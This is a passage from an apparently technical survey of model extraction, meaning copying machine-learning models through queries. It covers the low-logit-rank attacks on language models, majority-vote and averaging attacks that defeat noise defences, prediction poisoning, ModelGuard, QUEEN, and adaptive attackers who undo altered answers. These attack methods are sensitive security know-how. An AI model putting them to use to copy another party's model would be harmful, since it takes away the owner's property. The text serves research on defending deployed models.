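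Suppose $d$ is 2 and three columns of the table look like this:

| Prompt | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | ? |

The first two columns show that row C is half of row A plus half of row B. The missing score must therefore be 2, and the attacker can fill in the rest of row C without querying prompt C again.

Golowich and colleagues found that these tables have low rank, to a good approximation, in a wide range of modern language models. They used this to generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, including nonsensical ones. The size of the last layer limits how the scores for a single next token can vary, but it doesn't explain this result, because the tables cover whole responses. Nothing in the design of a transformer forces such tables to have low rank.

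*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an attacker can learn any model with approximately low logit rank by using logit queries, in which the attacker chooses a text and sees the model's scores for the next token. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra had earlier proved a similar result for models whose tables of probabilities, rather than scores, have low rank.

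The theorem wouldn't hold for an attacker who only sees samples of the model's text, if a common assumption is correct. Suppose a model writes random bits and then one final bit. With 90 percent probability, the final bit is the parity of the bits in a secret set of positions, and otherwise it is the opposite. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* notes that a model of rank 2 can express this distribution, called a noisy parity. Researchers widely assume that no efficient method can find the secret set from random samples. An attacker with logit queries can find it easily by submitting strings that each contain a single 1, because the probability of the final bit shows whether the position of that 1 is in the set.

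The measurements and the theorem together suggest that trained language models are unlike cryptographic functions. If a model's scores depended on a pseudorandom function for a large share of prompts, the model couldn't have low logit rank, because if it did, the attacker in the theorem could break the function. The evidence is weaker for rare prompts, because the theorem uses the average departure from low rank, and a model could behave unpredictably on a few rare prompts without changing that average much.

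The theorem doesn't establish how much it would cost to copy a commercial model, because a polynomial bound can still be very large. The guarantee also weakens as the model departs from exact low rank, so it could be too loose to be useful for long texts. Many services don't show scores for every token, and an owner can withdraw those scores, as happened in response to the last-layer attack.

### Hardness or lack of effort

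The networks that attackers have recovered completely are tiny compared with commercial ones. The network that Carlini and colleagues copied in 2020 has about 100,000 parameters. The image classifier that Oliynyk and colleagues copied by training has about 200 times as many, and Llama 3 405B about 4 million times as many. Even the larger networks in the partial attacks are poor classifiers. The two CIFAR-10 networks classified about 52 percent of test images correctly, while the best designs exceed 99 percent.

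The history of the field suggests that part of this gap reflects a lack of effort, since several obstacles that looked fundamental lasted only a few years. Attacks no longer needed an exponential search for signs after 2023, and returning only hard labels stopped being a complete defence in 2024. By the end of 2026, researchers were attacking curved units and 16-bit arithmetic, at least in isolated parts of a network. Many of these advances came from correcting specific mistakes in earlier methods, such as confusing bends in one layer with bends in another.

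Other obstacles look harder to overcome. The effort needed to recover each parameter rose more than a thousandfold from the one-layer attack to the eight-layer attack. More queries don't always help. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of bend points for one network, coverage rose only from 74.1 to 74.8 percent, because some weights never affected any bend that their method could find. The units that almost never switch also become exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper.

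The obstacles so far come from the method of finding and sorting bends. A different method might avoid them, so they don't show that recovery is cryptographically hard. Chen and colleagues' theorem does imply, under its assumptions, that no efficient attack works on every ReLU network, so the polynomial-time attacks must fail on some. Carlini and colleagues accept that their attack could fail on a network designed to resist it, but they expect such failures to be unlikely in normally trained networks. Nobody has shown that training produces the structures in the hardness proofs. Whether an efficient method exists for large networks remains an open question.

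That uncertainty should give an owner little reassurance, because a copy can be useful without being exact. Oliynyk and colleagues needed 45,000 hard labels to train a close copy of their large image classifier, while Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of raw scores to recover most of a tiny network. Exact recovery would mainly benefit an attacker who needs the copy to match the original on unusual inputs, or who has no suitable images to train on.

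## Can answers be altered to stop copying without harming honest users?

In a perturbation defence, a model's owner changes some answers before users see them, in the hope that a copy trained on the altered answers will be poor. Honest customers get altered answers too, because the owner usually can't tell them from attackers. The defence's utility loss is the average harm to honest customers' answers.

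Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose a test for such defences: a defence is useful only if it lowers the copy's accuracy by more percentage points than it lowers the served model's. If both fall by the same amount, the owner could have done as well by deploying a worse model.

### Random errors and majority votes

The simplest defence gives a wrong answer at random some of the time. If the server decides afresh for every query, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and keep the most common answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this defeats any such defence for two-class models, provided that no input gets a wrong answer with probability above some $\rho$ less than one half. Suppose an attack needs $q$ queries when all answers are correct, and fails with probability at most $\delta$. Against the defence, the attacker needs at most

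$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries and fails with probability at most $2\delta$.

The proof shows that a vote over $r$ repeats of one input is wrong with probability at most $e^{-r(1-2\rho)^2/8}$. The attack needs $q$ labels, so the probability that any of them is wrong is at most $qe^{-r(1-2\rho)^2/8}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives the number of repeats for each input.

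Suppose an owner makes 40 percent of answers wrong, which few customers would tolerate. The linear classifier with 64 inputs took 900 queries to copy when its answers were correct. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction in the formula is 200 and the logarithm is 11.4, so the attacker repeats each input about 2,280 times. The attack then takes about 2 million queries, which cost $205 at the Amazon price.

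The formula overstates the cost. Under a tighter standard bound, the same vote needs a quarter as many repeats and costs about $51. An attacker also doesn't have to be sure of every label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a published method for noisy answers, which splits the 64-dimensional problem into 63 smaller ones and combines the results. With 40 percent of answers wrong, it copied the classifier just as closely using 36,546 queries, for $3.65.

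No method could do much better than that. A correct yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit of information, but an answer that is wrong 40 percent of the time carries at most 0.029 bits. By the same counting argument as before, the minimum therefore rises from about 840 queries to about 29,000. Making 40 percent of the answers wrong raises the cost of copying from 9 cents to about $3.

Voting on repeated queries is less practical for someone copying a neural network, who needs answers on many different inputs. With a budget of 45,000 queries, an attacker who repeated each one ten times could cover only 4,500 images. But the attacker can train on the noisy answers instead, because random errors on similar inputs partly cancel. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) tested this in *Model Privacy* on a model that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. When the server randomly shuffled some of its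 probabilities, an attacker with 1,000 to 5,000 queries could build a good copy about as easily as with no defence.

### Errors that stay the same

A copier gains nothing by repeating a query if the owner gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. The server can decide whether to flip an answer by applying a pseudorandom function to the input, so it doesn't need to store a list of errors. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that repeated queries then return identical answers.

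An attacker can still ask about neighbouring inputs. Suppose the lender with a secret cutoff flips 40 percent of its decisions in this way. A score of exactly 0.5 might always get the wrong answer, but about 60 percent of the scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005 get the right one, so taking the majority answer across that range works nearly as well as repeating one query.

To prevent this, the owner has to give neighbouring inputs the same error. The lender could move its cutoff from 0.60 to 0.62 and reject everyone who scores in between. No amount of voting or averaging would reveal the original cutoff. But the lender would then be serving its customers a different model, and an attacker who found the 0.62 cutoff would have a copy exactly as good as the service. The original model might be better, but no customer would benefit from it.

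The same reasoning applies to more complicated models. If the served model differs from the owner's original on 5 percent of users' inputs, and a copy agrees with the served model on 99 percent, the copy differs from the original on at most 6 percent. Customers also get nearly all of the copy's errors.

So random errors tend to cancel out, and systematic ones usually reach honest users as well as the attacker. To harm the attacker more than honest users, an owner has to put the errors where honest users won't notice them, or find errors that do more damage to a learning method than to someone who just reads the answers.

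### Errors on unusual inputs

Honest users need accurate answers only on the inputs they send. On all other inputs, the server can be wrong more than half the time, and a majority vote of its answers will then give the wrong label.

Giving wrong answers to queries that don't resemble natural data could hurt attackers who invent their queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a statistical test to distinguish the queries made by two active-learning methods from natural data, and it succeeded on every dataset they tried. Zhao and colleagues describe a defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, called adaptive misinformation, that detects queries unlike the training data and answers them incorrectly.

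Adaptive misinformation does little against an attacker who has ordinary inputs. Cheng, Zhu and Zheng (2025) observe in *MISLEADER* that most existing defences assume attackers will send unusual inputs. In the experiments on toxic comments, the defence had limited effect, especially when the attacker's comments came from the same source as the training data or when the attacker sent many queries.

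Deliberately giving wrong answers to unusual inputs can also harm honest customers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that some real tasks involve such inputs. A hospital with a new type of scanner might send images unlike any in the training data, and the server would give it wrong answers about real patients.

### Errors near the boundary

An attacker who chooses queries efficiently sends many of them close to the boundary between classes, so an owner might put the errors there. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) designed such a defence for linear classifiers in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*. The owner trains a distribution of accurate classifiers, and the server draws a new one for every query. Almost all of the classifiers give the same answer far from the boundary, but they often differ close to it, where the answer is little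 better than random.

According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the defence's designers reported no notable loss of accuracy. On 15 datasets, an attacker's estimate of the classifier typically had ten times the error it had when the server used a single classifier, with or without added noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the defence also stopped their best active-learning attacks. The queries were so close to the boundary that about half the answers were wrong, so neither voting nor the method designed for noise could recover the classifier.

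They then broke the defence with a much simpler attack. The attacker sends random queries spread evenly in all directions, reverses the sign of each query that gets a "no", and averages all the queries. The average points in roughly the same direction as the classifier's weights.

A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ returns "yes" whenever the first number in a query is positive. The query $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets a "yes". The query $(-0.6, 0.8)$ gets a "no", so the attacker reverses it to $(0.6, -0.8)$. The average of these two queries is $(0.6, 0)$, which points along the weights. With many random queries, the sideways parts cancel in the same way. Wrong answers do little damage to the attacker's estimate because they occur mainly near the boundary. If the query $(0.01, 1)$ wrongly gets a "no", it moves the total by only 0.01 in the wrong direction along the weights, and its sideways part cancels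 like the others.

The attack needed at most 10,000 queries, costing up to $1, to get within a distance of 0.1 of the true weights, and about 10 million, costing about $1,000, to get within 0.001. Without the defence, an active learner had reached 0.001 with between 135 and 700 queries, depending on the dataset. So the defence increased the number of queries needed for a precise copy more than ten-thousandfold, which might deter someone who needs to know exactly where the boundary lies. An attacker who only wants a free classifier doesn't need that precision, because two classifiers at a distance of 0.1 disagree on only about 3 percent of inputs if the inputs are evenly spread in all directions.

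Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, analyse a defence that gives random answers in a chosen region. Suppose the lender's true cutoff is 0.60, scores are evenly spread, and the server tosses a coin for every score between 0.60 and 0.62. Two percent of applicants get a coin toss, so 1 percent get a wrong decision. The attacker can find this band easily, but the answers look the same whether the true cutoff is 0.60 or 0.62. Guessing between them gives a copy that is either perfect or wrong on 2 percent of applicants, so the attacker's average error is 1 percent, the same as the honest users'. Xian and colleagues derive this equality for two-class models in general, when the attacker chooses a function that best fits the answers and the queries resemble users' inputs.

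However, counting wrong answers can overstate the harm to users. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) considers services that return a decision, such as which delivery route to take. Near the point where the best choice switches from one route to another, both cost almost the same, so a customer given the wrong one loses little. The paper proves a limit on this loss, and its experiments show that altered decisions can increase the copy's error within the numbers of queries tested. It leaves for future work the case where attackers take the defence into account.

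### Changing the probabilities but not the label

Many customers of a classifier read only the chosen class, so an owner could alter the probabilities returned with it without their noticing. Tramèr and colleagues tried the mildest change, rounding the probabilities. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened their attack on some models but had no effect on their attack on regression trees, which predict numbers.

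Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, adapted from a method for altering the text that language models produce, changes the probabilities more aggressively. The owner keeps a small hidden network that stands in for the attacker's copy. For each query, the server estimates which changes to the probabilities would make that network worse if it trained on them. It then shifts the probabilities in that direction as far as it can, up to a set strength, without changing which class comes first, so the served model's accuracy stays the same. The calculation depends only on the input, so an attacker learns nothing more by repeating a query.

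The defence greatly reduced the accuracy of copies trained on soft labels, but an attacker could avoid the damage by ignoring the probabilities:

| Dataset | Copy from soft labels, no defence | Copy from soft labels, with defence | Copy from hard labels, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |

In these experiments, soft labels gave the attacker almost no advantage even without the defence, because the served models were too confident. On CIFAR-10, they assigned a top probability above 99.999 percent to half of all images.

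Altering the probabilities harms customers who need them. An insurer that sets premiums from estimated risks would get misleading numbers, even though the most likely class was always correct. Such customers might be better off with hard labels and a warning that no probabilities are available.

Ullah and Khojasteh also tried changing the top class on some inputs. An attacker who knows about this can train on whichever kind of label gives the better copy. Against that attacker, for each point of accuracy the served model lost, the copy lost between 0.81 and 1.35 points on CIFAR-100, and between 0.97 and 1.07 on CIFAR-10. This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Xian and colleagues derived. For other defences that alter probabilities, such as ModelGuard, it also matters how much of the alteration an attacker can undo.

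### Noise that doesn't average out

Wang, Yang and Ding's theory gives a more general way to compare defences, including those for models that return numbers. Its central quantity is the privacy level, which measures how badly an attacker must do after $n$ queries:

$$\mathrm{PL}_n = \inf_{\text{attacks}}\;\sup_{f^*}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f^*, \hat{f}_n)\right].$$

Here $f^*$ is the owner's original function, $\hat{f}_n$ is the copy, and $\ell$ measures the difference between them. An attack's worst-case error is its expected error on the function that is hardest for it to copy. The privacy level is the lowest worst-case error that any attack can achieve. Utility loss is the average difference between the original and altered answers on a user's queries. Wang, Yang and Ding compare only defences with the same utility loss, and prefer the one with the higher privacy level.

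For numerical answers, the theory measures both utility loss and privacy level by average squared difference. If an owner adds 0.1 to every answer, the utility loss is 0.01. An attacker who learns the altered function perfectly has a copy whose error is also 0.01. The privacy level is therefore positive even though the copy is as good as the service customers receive, because the theory compares the copy with the original function. A defence adds more error to the copy than to customers' answers only if its privacy level exceeds its utility loss.

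Most of the results assume that attackers and honest users draw their inputs from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a defence can't succeed by giving bad answers on unusual inputs.

Adding independent random noise to answers is a poor defence. If the served model is a linear regression, the attacker's error still falls in proportion to $1/n$. For two-class linear models with hard labels, flipping answers independently doesn't change the rate at which the error falls, as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong.

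Correlated noise is harder to remove by averaging. Suppose the server adds errors that drift slowly, so an answer that is too high is usually near many others that are too high. In the version that Wang, Yang and Ding analyse, the correlation between two errors $k$ queries apart shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the correlation last longer. If errors have a typical size of 1 and are independent, their average over 10,000 answers is typically about 0.01. If they are correlated with $\gamma = 0.2$, it is about 0.4, ignoring constants.

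For a function of two inputs that never changes abruptly, the attacker's error falls as $n^{-0.5}$ with independent noise and as $n^{-0.2}$ with this correlated noise. Again ignoring constants, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries with independent noise and 100,000 times as many with correlated noise. These rates hold whatever learning method the attacker uses, if the queries are random and independent.

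An attacker who knows a few true answers from another source may be able to get around this. The slower rate comes from the average of the noise, which moves the whole copy up or down by about the same amount. The shape of the function remains as easy to learn as with independent noise. The attacker could compare the true answers with the copy, estimate the shift and subtract it.

An owner who receives all the queries at once can make copying harder by sorting them and giving similar errors to neighbouring inputs. If the function has one input and the queries are evenly spaced, the attacker then needs about 45 times as many queries to halve the copy's error, compared with about 3 times for independent noise. The attacker can prevent the sorting by waiting for each answer before sending the next query.

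Correlated noise can also hurt honest users in a way that utility loss doesn't measure. If a retailer added up sales forecasts for 10,000 shops, independent errors would largely cancel in the total, but correlated errors would not. Both kinds of noise cause the same utility loss, as the theory defines it, because they make each individual forecast equally inaccurate.

### Errors aimed at one learning method

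Some of the strongest results in *Model Privacy* assume that the owner knows how the attacker learns. One defence, Order Disguise, protects a polynomial, such as a quadratic, from an attacker whose method automatically selects a polynomial, usually the simplest one that fits the answers well. The server adds errors that follow a polynomial with a much higher power, so the attacker selects one that is too complicated. The server also chooses the errors so that the selected polynomial predicts badly on new inputs.

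For example, if the copy wrongly includes the term $0.01x^{10}$, the resulting error is at most 0.01 for inputs between −1 and 1, but about 10 when $x = 2$. If most users' inputs lie between −1 and 1, those users see only small errors, while the copy is useless on much larger inputs.

Wang, Yang and Ding prove that the ratio of privacy level to utility loss can grow without limit as the number of queries increases. In their simulations with a quadratic, Order Disguise was the only one of five options, including no defence, with a ratio above one. But in one set of simulations the errors were about as large as the answers, which would make the service nearly worthless. The theorem also relies on the copy making enormous errors on inputs so extreme that the attacker is unlikely to query them. Those inputs dominate the average squared error, but a copy that fails only on them could still satisfy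 almost every user.

An attacker can also use nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts by averaging the answers to the most similar past queries. Wang, Yang and Ding prove that no defence can raise the privacy level against this method above a constant multiple of the utility loss, if the function is reasonably smooth, inputs lie in a bounded range and the attacker sends enough queries. The privacy level depends on the attacker's best available method, so the same limit applies when the attacker can choose other methods as well.

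This limit may matter little for models with many inputs, because the number of queries needed can be impossibly large. With 64 inputs, the error bound for nearest neighbours falls as $n^{-1/32}$ even if the owner uses no defence. Halving it would take about 4 billion times as many queries. So the theorem supports the view that accurate answers always permit copying, but it doesn't show that copying an image classifier this way is practical.

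The table shows which of these results depend on knowing the attacker's learning method. All of them assume random, independent queries.

| Defence | Served model | Attacker's learning method | Copy's error as queries increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Smooth function | Any | Falls towards zero |
| Correlated noise | Smooth function | Any | Falls towards zero, but more slowly |
| Same number added to every answer | Smooth function | Nearest neighbours | Stays near the utility loss |
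| Order Disguise | Polynomial | Polynomials, with the highest power chosen automatically | Can rise far above the utility loss |
| Independent flips, fewer than half | Linear classifier | Any that produces a linear classifier | Falls as fast as with no defence |
| Shifted boundary | Linear classifier | Any that produces a linear classifier | Stays near the utility loss |

Wang, Yang and Ding also designed a defence for the toxic-comment model, which its owner had trained on about 160,000 labelled comments. Without a defence, an attacker could reach about 90 percent of the model's performance for $10 if each query costs a cent. Their defence, Misleading Shift, moves every answer towards the most common class among the queries. The resulting copies labelled almost every comment as the same class.

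Customers get the shifted answers too. Suppose the original model gives a comment an 80 percent chance of being toxic, and the server multiplies the odds of "normal" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The customer sees 35 percent and may leave the comment up. An attacker who suspects a shift can correct for it more easily than an unsuspecting customer, because the shift doesn't change how the comments rank by score. Someone who knows that about 10 percent of comments are toxic can flag the 10 percent with the highest scores.

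### Why differential privacy doesn't solve the problem

Adding noise works well in differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. A small $\epsilon$ gives strong protection.

Suppose a statistics office wants to publish the average income of 10,000 people, with incomes capped at $200,000. Changing one person's income changes the average by at most $20. Adding random noise of about $20 therefore makes it hard to tell what any one person earns, and the average is still accurate enough for almost any purpose. Noise works here because the secret is each person's income, while the useful information is the average, which barely depends on any one income.

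In model extraction, the function that the noise hides from a copier is also what customers pay to learn. Suppose a lender applies the same requirement to the decision itself, so that an answer barely reveals whether the model would approve an applicant. With $\epsilon = 1$, the server can return the true decision at most 73 percent of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 52 percent, hardly better than a coin toss.

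Tramèr and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement that a query should not help an attacker distinguish between models with nearly the same parameters. This could prevent exact recovery, but an attacker could still make a close copy, because models with nearly the same parameters usually give nearly the same answers. To prevent even a rough copy, noise in the answers would have to hide the differences between models that behave very differently, and customers need to see those differences.

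Xian and colleagues discuss a defence that applies differential privacy only near the boundary between classes. In one set of experiments, it flipped 48 percent of the answers in that region. After 1,000 queries, about 90 percent of all the answers served were still correct, while the copies agreed with the original on only about 62 percent of inputs. The defence appears to harm copies much more than honest users, but Xian and colleagues think the copies were poor because 1,000 queries gave the attacker too little data.

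Training a model with differential privacy doesn't prevent copying. It limits what the finished model reveals about each person in the training data, but customers still get accurate answers, and an attacker can train a copy on those answers.

Noise might still help an owner detect a copy. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise from differential privacy to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. The owner can then measure how closely a suspicious model's embeddings match the noisy ones. *CREDIT* proves limits on the chance of accusing an independent model or missing a copied one, but more noise also makes the service less useful.

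## What can a defence assume about an attacker who adapts?

Many defences that alter a model's answers fail because the attacker does something the owner didn't plan for. Researchers call such an attacker adaptive, but the word covers three abilities, each of which breaks a different assumption.

An attacker may choose each query based on earlier answers, which breaks any guarantee that relies on queries arriving at random or all at once. For example, someone trying to narrow the lender's secret cutoff to a band 1/128 wide would need 127 evenly spaced scores if they had to submit them all in advance, but only seven if they could choose each score after seeing the previous reply.

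An attacker may also find out which defence the owner uses, then choose queries and a learning method to suit it. A defence that assumes attackers learn in a particular way can then fail. Order Disguise ruins a copy only if the attacker fits polynomials and lets a program choose the highest power. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' defence held against attackers who query near the decision boundary, but not against one who averages random queries.

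Finally, an attacker may spread queries over many accounts. This breaks defences that keep a running total for each customer, such as the computing puzzles. It doesn't help against a defence that treats every query alike, because an attacker who collects 50,000 altered answers gets the same ones through one account or a thousand.

### Why it matters who chooses last

Tests of defences that alter a model's answers mostly concern attackers who know the defence, and the outcome then depends on whether the defender or the attacker chooses first. The table gives invented figures for a copy's accuracy under two defences and two attacks.

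| | Generated images, many accounts | Real photographs, one account |
|---|---|---|
| Owner gives wrong answers to unusual inputs | 50% | 90% |
| Owner limits each account to 1,000 queries | 90% | 50% |

For each attack, some defence holds the copy to 50 percent. But neither defence does so against both attacks. If $A(d,a)$ is the copy's accuracy under defence $d$ and attack $a$, then

$$\max_a \min_d A(d,a) = 50\%, \qquad \min_d \max_a A(d,a) = 90\%.$$

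The left side is the result when the owner chooses last, and the right side is the result when the attacker does. An owner could use both defences, but an attacker could respond with real photographs and many accounts.

The owner might instead pick a defence by a secret coin toss, which would limit either attack to 70 percent on average. But the choice is hard to keep secret, because an attacker could send a few generated images and see whether the answers make sense. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing attack, D-DAE, that includes a detector for unknown defences.

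In practice, the attacker usually chooses a method after the owner has chosen a defence. Cheng and colleagues note that the owner has to design the defence without access to the attacker's data or training method. The owner can change the defence for future queries, but that doesn't protect answers an attacker has already stored. Testing a defence against older attacks therefore gives weak evidence that it works, because the people who designed those attacks couldn't respond to it.

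### Prediction poisoning and the attempt to undo it

When a network trains on an example, it adjusts its parameters in the direction that brings its output closer to the given answer. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes a server that searches for an altered answer that would turn the attacker's adjustment as far as possible from the direction the true answer would produce.

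*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the answer a customer receives as a weighted average of the true answer and a poisoned one. Suppose the true probabilities for three classes are 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the poisoned answer puts everything on the third class. If the poisoned answer has a weight of 0.3, the customer receives 49, 14 and 37 percent. The first class still ranks highest, but the third now looks plausible.

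Orekondy and colleagues reported that the defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85, with minimal impact on benign users. The 85-fold increase must come from an easy task. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so a copy of the undefended model must have been wrong less than 1.2 percent of the time.

An attacker who knows how a server alters its answers can try to reverse the change. Suppose the server always moves 20 percentage points from the likelier of two classes to the other, so that 80/20 becomes 60/40. An attacker who knows this can move the 20 points back.

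For more complicated alterations, Tang and colleagues' attacker builds a lookup table by generating many plausible original answers, applying the defence to each, and recording the pairs. When the server returns an altered answer, the attacker averages all the originals in the table that lead to it, which minimises the expected squared error. D-DAE instead estimates the original with a neural network, which the attacker trains on pairs of original and altered answers from their own models.

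### Limiting what an attacker can recover

The two versions of ModelGuard assume different attackers. ModelGuard-W assumes the attacker will train on roughly what the server returns, so it moves each answer as far from the original as set limits allow. ModelGuard-S assumes the attacker knows the defence and makes the best possible estimate of each original, so it returns the same answer for many different originals to keep the attacker from telling them apart. If every original from 70/30 to 90/10 comes back as 80/20, even an attacker with a complete lookup table can learn only that the original was in that range.

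The server keeps a list of past answers for each class. When a query arrives, the server computes the original answer and returns the first one on the list that is close enough to it. If none is close enough, the server adds the original answer to the end of the list and returns it.

The server takes the first match, not the nearest, so that a repeated query always gets the same reply. Under a nearest-match rule, a new entry on the list could change the reply, which would reveal that the query lies near the border between two groups. Tang and colleagues tried that rule and sent the same 50,000 photographs twice. Depending on the dataset, between 393 and 2,443 replies changed. For the changed replies on one dataset, averaging each pair of replies cut the attacker's mean error from 0.300 to 0.193.

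All customers have to share one list. If each account had its own, the account's first query in every class would get an unaltered answer, and an attacker could collect more of these answers by opening new accounts.

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on every possible method of recovery, including methods that use unlimited computing power. Let $Y$ be the original answers to $N$ queries, each with $C$ probabilities, let $\hat{Y}$ be the altered answers, and let $\tilde{Y}$ be the attacker's estimate of the originals. Then

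$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{Y}-Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat{Y})\right).$$

Here $h(Y\mid\hat{Y})$ is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the originals remain once the attacker has seen the altered answers. If a single number is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width 0.2, its entropy is $\ln 0.2$, so the bound on the expected squared error is $0.2^2/(2\pi e)$, or about 0.0023. The best guess, the middle of the range, has an expected squared error of about 0.0033. The formula applies only to numbers that are free to vary. Any answer the attacker knows to be unaltered must therefore be left out, as must one probability from each of the other answers, because the probabilities in an answer add up to 1.

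The bound limits how well an attacker can recover probabilities, not how good a copy can be. ModelGuard never changes the top class, so the attacker always has the original hard labels to train on.

Tang and colleagues tested both defences on four image classifiers. Two recognised the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 categories, one recognised 256 kinds of object (Caltech256), and one recognised 200 species of bird (CUB200). The attacker sent 50,000 photographs from other collections and trained a copy with the same design as the served model. In the table, "not adapted" means the attacker trained the copy on the answers as received, and "best attack" refers to the most accurate copy from any attack tested.

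| Dataset | No defence | Poisoning, not adapted | Poisoning, best attack | ModelGuard-S, not adapted | ModelGuard-S, best attack | Hard labels only, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 66.2% | 82.8% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 49.9% | 71.2% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 65.3% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

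Prediction poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy by 4 to 21 points when the attacker didn't adapt, but by less than one point under the best attack. ModelGuard-S still lowered it by 2.5 to 15.7 points under the best attack. Testing a defence only against an attacker who doesn't adapt can be misleading. In such a test on Caltech256, ModelGuard-W looked like the strongest defence, holding the copy to 56.0 percent accuracy, but the best attack reached 80.8 percent.

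The lookup-table attack had some help that a real attacker would lack. To keep the table manageable, Tang and colleagues filled it with answers close to the originals, which the attacker is trying to find. D-DAE doesn't need this help, and against prediction poisoning it still reached 80.2 percent accuracy on Caltech256 and 60.9 percent on CUB200, where it recovered about half of the accuracy lost to poisoning. So the case against prediction poisoning is solid, but the lookup-table attack probably overstates how completely attackers can undo it.

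Neither defence changed the served models' accuracy, which ranged from 75.1 percent on CIFAR-100 to 93.7 percent on CIFAR-10, but both made the probabilities less useful. Tang and colleagues measure this loss by adding up the sizes of the changes in an answer's probabilities. The earlier change from 70, 20 and 10 percent to 49, 14 and 37 gives a total of 0.54. The largest possible total is 2, and they allowed up to 1. Within that limit, a server could turn 98, 1 and 1 percent into 48, 26 and 26, which would mislead anyone who acts on the model's confidence.

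Attackers did about as well against ModelGuard-S as against a server that returned only hard labels, but ModelGuard-S still gives customers some information through its probabilities. Customers can use these to spot unfamiliar inputs, because a model tends to be less confident about them. Given a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, a customer who gets only hard labels has to guess which is which. When ModelGuard-S changed the probabilities by up to 0.75, customers could still tell the two apart at least 80 percent of the time.

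### QUEEN's results and its claimed bound

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) try to make the copy unlearn. For each class, their server marks out a region around the most typical training examples and tracks how much of it a customer's queries have covered. Once coverage passes a threshold, the server starts returning reversed answers, calculated as $2s - y$, where $y$ is the original answer and $s$ is the average answer of several networks the owner has trained to stand in for the copy.

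Suppose the model's answer is 90/10 and the stand-ins' average is 60/40. Returning the model's answer would move a copy's estimate for the first class from 60 up towards 90. The server instead returns 30/70, which moves the estimate down by the same amount. When this calculation gives a negative probability, the server uses the closest valid answer in the same direction.

Copies that trained on these answers as they arrived did no better than guessing. The results changed completely when the attacker ignored the probabilities or tried to recover the originals:

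| Dataset | Copy from answers as received | Copy from labels alone | Best copy | Best copy if the server returns only hard labels | Points of accuracy the served model lost to QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 53.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 1.9 |
| CUB200 | 0.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 76.5% | 1.7 |
| Caltech256 | 0.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 3.7 |

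An owner could return only hard labels without losing any accuracy, so hard labels are a fair baseline for judging the QUEEN defence when customers don't need probabilities. Compared with this baseline, QUEEN lowered the best copy's accuracy on CUB200 by 6.3 points and the served model's by 1.7, which is a real gain. On Caltech256, both lost about the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the served model lost 2.7 points and the copy only 1.

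Chen, Zhu and colleagues compare QUEEN only with ModelGuard-W, the version of ModelGuard that did worse against adaptive attackers in Tang and colleagues' tests. Figures from the two papers also aren't directly comparable. With the same datasets and network designs, and no defence, the CUB200 copy was 80.8 percent accurate in one paper and 71.3 percent in the other.

QUEEN tracks coverage separately for each customer, so an attacker with enough accounts could keep each one below the threshold. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reply that the owner could detect related network addresses, and that a widely distributed attack would cost more. Tracking coverage across all customers together would prevent this, but ordinary use would soon pass the threshold and everyone would start to get reversed answers.

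They also offer a formula for how many honest answers an owner can give in the sensitive region while limiting what a copy can learn:

$$\hat{\eta} = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For an error of 1 percent and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives about 18,400 answers. This can't be a general limit on copying, because seven chosen queries are enough to copy the lender's cutoff with less than 1 percent error.

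The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the error rate in a random sample is likely to be from the true rate. Someone testing a finished copy can use it to decide how many test inputs they need for a reliable measurement. It is a mistake to conclude that a copy trained on fewer answers than that must be bad.

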